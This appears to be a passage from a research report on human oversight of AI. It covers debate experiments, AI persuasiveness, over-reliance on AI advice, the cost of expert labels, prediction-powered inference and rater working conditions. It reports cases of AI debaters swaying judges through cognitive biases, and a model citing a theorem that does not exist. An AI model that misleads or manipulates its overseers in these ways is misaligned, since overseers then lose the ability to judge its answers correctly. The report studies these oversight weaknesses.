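A rater who reads a critique sees only one side of the argument. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers and a less knowledgeable rater decides which is right. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when an opponent has an incentive to expose it. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the rater can question the adviser.

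Early experiments gave debaters more knowledge than the rater by letting only the debaters read a story. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and reported that debate led to more accurate verdicts than a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker raters, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. So persuasive skill needn't mislead a rater if both sides have it and one side has better evidence.

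Hiding a text from raters only imperfectly simulates a lack of expertise, though. A debater can quote the missing facts to a rater who hasn't read a story, but a rater who lacks expertise may have every relevant fact on the screen and still be unable to use it. In one of the First Proof solutions, the model cited a theorem that didn't exist, and an opponent could have told the rater to open the paper and look. In another error, the model claimed that a result held everywhere when it held only almost everywhere. An opponent could point this out, but a non-expert would then have to decide which debater to believe. McAleese and colleagues call the reading tasks a "toy setting", though a valuable one for early research.

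Results were weaker when nothing was hidden from the rater. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate in this setting didn't consistently beat letting the rater answer the question without a debate. Khan, Kenton and their colleagues used models that are now outdated, so newer AI debaters might do better or be more misleading.

### Newer debates with human raters

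Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate led to more accurate verdicts and did less to entrench mistakes. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and 9.9% with a debate.

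Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 507 people in five conditions and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and adviser. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The model's advantage over participants was its knowledge of the topic, not access to a hidden text. Each debater spoke three times, in at most 100 words. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

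| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had only confused everyone into guessing at random. The percentages imply that 92 people were in this group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy after the debate runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The 8.9-point lead over the single-adviser group could also be due to chance.

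The votes and confidence ratings are more encouraging. Among people who were at least 85% confident after seeing a debate, 75% were right. They gave 27.6% of the verdicts, so a developer who kept only confident labels would discard nearly three-quarters of them all. Having people discuss the debate with each other brought no further benefit. AI raters benefited less consistently from debate, and some became less accurate.

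Debate may favour the better speaker rather than the side that is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read a debate about a detective story and decide who was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit known biases in human judgement, without changing the facts of the story. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

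The interval around that figure is wide (2.9 to 14.2 points), and the researchers kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI rater. The study therefore shows that style can affect verdicts even when an opponent replies, but not how often a trained debater would discover such a style.

Raters were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the difference may be because the two stories in which the truthful side spoke second were harder.

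### Persuasion

The more persuasive AI systems are, the more damage a misleading AI adviser could do. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

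The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This agrees with earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that in that work, the factual richness of the answers mattered more than tailoring them to the listener.

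These experiments measured how far people changed their minds, which people can do for good reasons, so they don't show that AI makes raters less accurate. But a rater with a few minutes can't check thirty claims, and if most of them are true, the rater may well accept the false one that decides the question. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study already struggled with one short argument per question. Limiting the length of critiques and arguments, as Carro and colleagues did, would probably reduce the advantage, though none of these studies tested whether it makes verdicts more accurate.

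### What to show the rater

*Over-reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is wrong and doing worse than one would alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites two findings on this problem from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si and colleagues, 2023). People avoided over-reliance when they got retrieved passages. Explanations for both sides also reduced over-reliance, but they made people trust the AI too little when it was right.

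Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's advice cause the problem. Raters checked the accuracy of individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Across 1,918 sentences, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. A developer would want people to judge those sentences, but the assistant's advice is least reliable on them.

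Different groups of raters saw different parts of the assistant's output for these sentences:

| What raters saw | Rater accuracy when the AI was right | Rater accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

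Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right but hurt when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Showing only quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As with GopherCite, software ensured that every quotation came from the page, so raters only had to judge whether the passage was relevant and trustworthy.

Showing raters two opposed cases removed both the over-reliance and the benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both cases. The two sides never replied to each other, so this was a weak form of debate, without the rebuttals that are supposed to expose false claims.

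The researchers then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and a majority vote of raters otherwise. This combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% when the raters had quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The method works only if the confidence score is informative, as it was here. If the AI is highly confident in a wrong verdict, raters have no chance to correct it.

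Another way to limit over-reliance is to have raters commit to an answer before they see any advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this helped. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants came up with a similar method. They asked the model for definitions and individual facts before asking for its answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence how they read the facts.

The best form of help can also change as raters improve, so results from a single test on new raters may not hold later. In a later round, after the raters had practised, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations then no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than working alone.

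## What judgements cost and how to spend a fixed budget

Quotations and critiques can make raters more accurate, but developers still have to pay people to read them. A judgement costs the rater's hourly rate multiplied by the time it takes. Both vary widely, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many cheap labels and a few expensive ones, or combine the two.

### What raters earn

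Most published pay rates come from the companies that recruit raters. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, collects 2026 pay figures from Mercor, an American company that supplies professionals to AI developers.

| Work | Pay per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's summary of data from job sites |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's summary of data from job sites |
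| Licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance | $75–200 | Mercor's summary of data from job sites |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Mercor's adverts |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Mercor's adverts |
| Finance experts at Mercor | $60–180 | Mercor's adverts |

These are all company claims. Mercor says on its website that its contractors average $111 an hour, while its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says about $125. The few individual accounts fit the adverts. An Italian lawyer says his legal assignments start at around $80, and a doctor says the work pays as well as medicine.

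Some specialists earn far more, up to $1,000 an hour according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). By contrast, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a general rater who started on $15 an hour. Over three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour, below the British minimum wage.

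A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each per day, or 1.2 hours of work at the average rate. Some contractors fit the work around another job, and others want more hours but can't get them.

The developer also pays more than the rater receives. Mercor pays out $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and Dagens PS reports that Mercor's gross revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June. If these figures are comparable, an hour that earns a contractor $111 costs the developer around $150.

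### From an hour to a verdict

The cost of a judgement depends at least as much on how long it takes as on the hourly rate. At $100 an hour, a JudgmentBench comparison, which took lawyers just under two minutes, would cost about $3, while a GDPval comparison, which took over an hour, would cost more than $100.

GDPval shows how quickly this adds up. At an hour each, the 1,980 comparisons for each model (nine on each of 220 tasks) come to nearly a full working year for one person, and the seven models in the main results would take almost seven years. (The true total may be lower, because a grader could rank several pieces of work together.)

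Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they saw a task. At the median wage for their occupations, about $47 an hour, that time would cost $86, and 1,980 hours would cost about $94,000. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate the cost of hiring such experienced people. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, the same hours would cost about $220,000 per model.

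Much of that money goes on judging the same tasks repeatedly, which is less informative than judging new ones. Suppose there are T tasks with k comparisons each, and that two comparisons on the same task have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average win rate is then

variance = σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)/(T × k)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single verdict, at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no label. If ρ is 0.3 (an assumption), nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. A single comparison on each of the 1,320 tasks in GDPval's full set would give 1.4 points, for two-thirds of the grading cost. But new tasks have to be written and reviewed, and a professional would charge about $400 for the work that an average GDPval task involves. Single comparisons also don't show how often graders agree.

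A developer has to pay experts again to grade each new model. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on decisions that European executives face, describes how adding newer models becomes less feasible as the original experts become unavailable. New experts would give somewhat different scores, so a fair comparison might require repeating the whole study.

Automatic graders avoid this problem and cost far less. *JudgeLM* (2023) used 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, which cost about $4,000, or four cents each.

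### Many cheap labels or a few expert ones

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to estimate what share of a model's answers are correct. Crowd labels cost $1 each and expert labels cost $100. (These prices are illustrative, as is the assumption that the experts are unbiased.) The crowd raters accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If 60% of the answers are right, the crowd raters will accept 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% of all answers, so their labels overestimate the correct share by ten percentage points.

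The standard way to weigh bias against random error is

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

where n is the number of labels. The square root of this is the typical size of the error. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per label, the two options come to

crowd: √(0.10² + 0.25/10,000) ≈ 0.100

experts: √(0² + 0.25/100) = 0.050

So the estimate from 10,000 crowd labels is off by about ten points, and the estimate from 100 expert labels is off by about five. More crowd labels wouldn't help, because nearly all of their error is bias, which doesn't shrink with sample size.

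The two options are equally good when bias² + 0.25/10,000 = 0.25/100, which gives a bias of 4.97 points. This break-even point depends heavily on the budget:

| Budget | Error of crowd labels with a 10-point bias | Error of expert labels | Break-even bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10.1 points | 15.8 points | 15.7 points |
| $10,000 | 10.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| $100,000 | 10.0 points | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

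The developer would do better to hire the biased crowd if it has less than about $2,500, because the few expert labels it could buy would be too noisy. With $100,000, it would have reason to hire experts even if the crowd's bias were only two points.

The crowd's bias matters less when comparing two models, because if the crowd overrates both by ten points, the difference between them is still right. But training a model can change the bias. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters' approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training while correctness barely changed, so anyone who measured progress by approval would have overestimated it by roughly that much.

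For this calculation, the developer also needs to estimate the crowd's bias by having someone better informed judge some of the same answers. Those judgements have other uses too.

### Correcting automatic grades with a few expert labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of cheap predictions. In evaluation, an automatic grader judges a large number N of answers, and experts and the grader both judge a smaller random sample of n others. The expert labels then correct the grader's average:

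estimate = (average of f over the N answers) + (average of y − f over the n answers)

Here f is the grader's verdict and y is the expert's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the grader passes 68% of 10,000 answers. On 200 others, it passes 70% and the experts pass 61%. The grader's pass rate is nine points too high on the sample, so the estimated expert pass rate on the 10,000 answers is 68 − 9, or 59%.

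The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, provided that the expert labels are right on average. A bad grader makes it noisier instead:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

The first term is tiny when N is large. The second depends on how much the gap between grader and expert varies from answer to answer.

Suppose the true pass rate is 60%, and the grader wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails. The variance of a single expert label is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so 200 expert labels alone give a variance of 0.24/200, or 0.0012. If the grader agrees with the experts on 85% of answers, y − f is 1 or −1 in 15% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.15. The combined estimate has a variance of

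0.24/10,000 + 0.15/200 = 0.000774

Getting the same precision without the grader would take 0.24/0.000774, or about 310, expert labels. The automatic grades therefore replace 110 expert labels, which would cost $11,000 at $100 each.

If agreement is only 66%, the variance of y − f is 0.34, which exceeds the expert labels' variance of 0.24. The combined estimate is then only as precise as one from 139 expert labels alone, so the developer would have done better to ignore the grader. In this example, the grader is useful only if it agrees with the experts more than about 76% of the time.

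The remedy is to give the automatic grades less weight. A later version of the method multiplies f by a number λ in both parts of the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value is

λ = Cov(y, f)/((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

where Cov(y, f) measures how far the two sets of verdicts rise and fall together.

| Agreement with experts | Value of 200 expert labels, full weight | Best λ | Value of 200 expert labels, best weight |
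|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 310 | 0.67 | 373 |
| 66% | 139 | 0.29 | 218 |

With the best weight, a poor grader does no harm but helps little. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of expert labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the predictions and the truth. The correlations in the table are 0.69 and 0.29, so the savings are about 47% and 9%.

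Automatic graders often have low agreement with human judges. GDPval's grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, though on a measure that gives half credit for ties. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of people's choices in about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. Under the rule, a grader with 68% agreement would save only about 13% of the human labels, assuming each side wins half the time and there are no ties.

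A grader's usefulness depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as how often it agrees with the experts. Suppose a lenient grader passes every right answer and 37.5% of the wrong ones. It also agrees with the experts 85% of the time, but it overstates the pass rate by 15 points. By the exact formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), 200 expert labels with this grader are worth about 366 at full weight, compared with 310 with the grader whose errors balance out. The lenient grader does better because expert labels can remove a consistent bias but not scattered errors.

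### How well the method works in practice

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six sets of translations that people had already scored in full. They hid most of the human scores, estimated the difference in quality between each pair of translation systems, and checked the estimates against the full set of scores.

The 95% confidence intervals calculated from one automatic grader's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. They were very narrow because the grader had scored so many translations, but many of them missed the true difference. Combining the same grader's scores with human scores brought the rate close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

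Gao and colleagues also measured how much developers save by having people judge both systems on the same inputs, which requires no automatic grader. Differences in difficulty between inputs then cancel out. Using different inputs for each system raised the variance of human-only comparisons by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. In the worst case, a developer would need 2.8 times as many labels to make up for it.

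*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* reports noticeable errors in its formulas with fewer than 20 expert labels. Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test can produce too many false positives with few labels, partly because it estimates λ from the same data. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' scores many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. This test misses more real differences but is more trustworthy.

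The method has limits that better statistics can't remove. It corrects the average score but not individual verdicts, so it does little for a developer who needs a reliable reward for each training example. Evaluators also have to measure the correction again for each model, because a grader that scores one model nine points too high may score another too low. The savings may also be capped when the grader is no better than the model it judges. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt with the subtitle "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data".

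### Sending the hard cases to people

When individual verdicts matter, a developer can use an automatic grader for most answers and pay people to judge the ones it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a grader judges 8,000 easy answers with 95% accuracy and 2,000 hard ones with 55% accuracy. It makes 400 mistakes on the easy answers and 900 on the hard ones. The developer can afford 1,000 expert verdicts, which are right 95% of the time.

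| Which answers the experts judge | Mistakes left in all 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,300 |
| 1,000 at random | 1,220 |
| 1,000 of the hard ones | 900 |

A developer can remove five times as many mistakes for the same money by spending it on hard answers. This assumes that the developer can tell which answers are hard, and that the experts are as accurate on those as on easier ones.

Some evidence supports sending only selected items to people. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) trained a model to decide which comparisons should go to people and which to a language model. The mixed labels produced better reward models than labels from either source alone. Requests of moderate complexity benefited most from human labels, perhaps because the most complex ones are hard for ordinary raters too. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people judged only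 the 15% of sentences on which the AI was least confident, and the combined verdicts were more accurate than the AI's alone.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* describes a similar approach to chatbot comparisons. The researchers trained a classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 would agree with people, so that they could use GPT-5.2's labels only where those labels were likely to be reliable. OpenAI sorted tasks more simply, excluding 12 of GDPval's 220 from automatic grading for reasons such as the grader lacking internet access or being unable to run the necessary software.

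A developer can also focus human effort on the comparisons that remain uncertain. If one model has already beaten another in 90 of 100 comparisons, another vote on that pair adds little information. Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results don't affect which comparisons people judge next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to cases where they do.

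Experts still don't review the answers that the grader gets wrong with confidence, and the hard cases they do review make the grader look less accurate than it is. In the example, it is wrong on 45% of the answers the experts see but only 13% of all answers. The developer can address both problems by also sending experts a random sample, or at least by giving every answer a known chance of selection and weighting the results accordingly.

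### Deciding whether people are still needed

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a language model can replace human raters on a task. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each rater in turn and compares, item by item, how well that rater and the model agree with the remaining raters. This is fairer than comparisons that score the model against an easier reference than the human rater.

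Because the model is cheaper than human raters, the test also lets researchers choose a margin, ε, by which the model can fall short and still be worth using. Suppose that a doctor does at least as well as the model on 80% of items, and the model does at least as well as the doctor on 75%. With a margin of 0.1, the model needs more than 70%, so its 75% beats this doctor if the result is statistically significant. The model passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters.

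If three doctors each judge 100 answers, taking ten minutes per answer at $150 an hour, the test costs $7,500. That could be worth spending before grading 10,000 answers automatically. On ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found that the best models of the time could replace people on some tasks but not others.

Their test assumes that the raters' collective view is close to the truth. If all three raters accept a persuasive mistake, a model that makes the same mistake will pass. So a developer who wants to measure correctness has to give the raters the time and sources to establish it, which makes the judgements expensive again.

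### Deadlines, unpaid work and surveillance

The calculations so far assume that money buys careful judgement, but some workers' accounts suggest that the conditions of paid work undermine that care. For a feature published in translation on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce and grade training data. Nearly all those who worked for Mercor described projects on which the requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay fell.

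One retail expert's limit for each task dropped from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Time-tracking software recorded what Chris, a television writer, did on his computer to the second, and the company could deduct time it classed as unproductive. He turned the software off while he read instructions so that he would look faster, and worked unpaid when he ran over. He feared managers would remove him from the project, as they seemed to have done to colleagues who admitted to being slow.

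Unpaid work also hides the real cost of a judgement. If a careful review takes five hours but the rater records three and a half, the developer will think three and a half is enough and may set the next time limit accordingly.

Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports a similar account from Victoria, a communications specialist. Soon after she joined a project, the client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. The workforce then tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about unclear guidelines, and the rubrics kept changing, which harms the labels as well as the workers.

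Some of these complaints have led to lawsuits. Bianet reports that Scale AI, another supplier, agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included unpaid waiting time and intrusive monitoring. In the same month, workers sued Mercor over a security breach that exposed recorded interviews and screenshots of their computers.

The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and stop cheating. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the software shows whether contractors are cutting corners and that Mercor had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs.

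Other workers are happier. For *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold of CNN interviewed Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who sees her work for Mercor as a way to make medical answers safe and accurate. She described stepping in when an answer was misleading or alarmist. Mercor contractors also told Advisor Perspectives that the pay was excellent. People with grievances may be more willing to talk to reporters, and companies choose which contractors to put forward, so neither set of accounts shows what is typical. The accounts also don't measure how accurate the judgements were. But Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, in which raters had only three minutes per question, gives some idea of what happens when raters lack time to check.

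### Doubtful experts and borrowed verdicts

Developers also have to trust that the experts are qualified. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, whom it screens with an AI-run video interview. Bianet reports that such interviews assess pace and hesitation as well as technical answers, and that some experienced applicants saw no pattern in who got hired. A low acceptance rate doesn't show that a company selects the people who grade best.

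If a fifth of the "expert" labels come from weak raters with the crowd's ten-point bias, the average has a bias of two points. In the earlier example, that bias hardly matters with a budget of $10,000, but with $100,000 it is larger than the random error.

Raters who copy a chatbot's verdict are harder to detect. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. A later study by the same group put the share at about 30%, and found that it fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and made it harder to use one. Those workers were writing text, which leaves traces such as pasted paragraphs and a recognisable style that a click on "correct" does not.

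Time pressure strengthens the temptation to use chatbots. The retail expert's employer was paying for human expertise and thought its tracking software ensured it. When her time limit reached three and a half hours, she turned off the software and asked chatbots to help her write questions that chatbots couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot make the questions sound more human.

Copied verdicts are especially harmful in prediction-powered inference, which relies on expert labels to reveal the grader's mistakes. In the example where the grader's scores were nine points too high, if 30% of the experts had repeated its verdicts, the measured gap would shrink to 6.3 points and the estimate would rise from 59% to 61.7%. The grader would also appear to agree with the experts more often, so the developer might hire fewer experts.

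Developers can look for raters who paste answers into a chatbot by including answers with planted errors that chatbots usually miss, like the misstated rules in Gull and colleagues' engineering solutions. A qualified engineer with enough time should catch many of these errors, while a rater who relies on a chatbot probably won't. At $100 a label, using one item in 20 as a test adds about $5 to the cost of each useful verdict.
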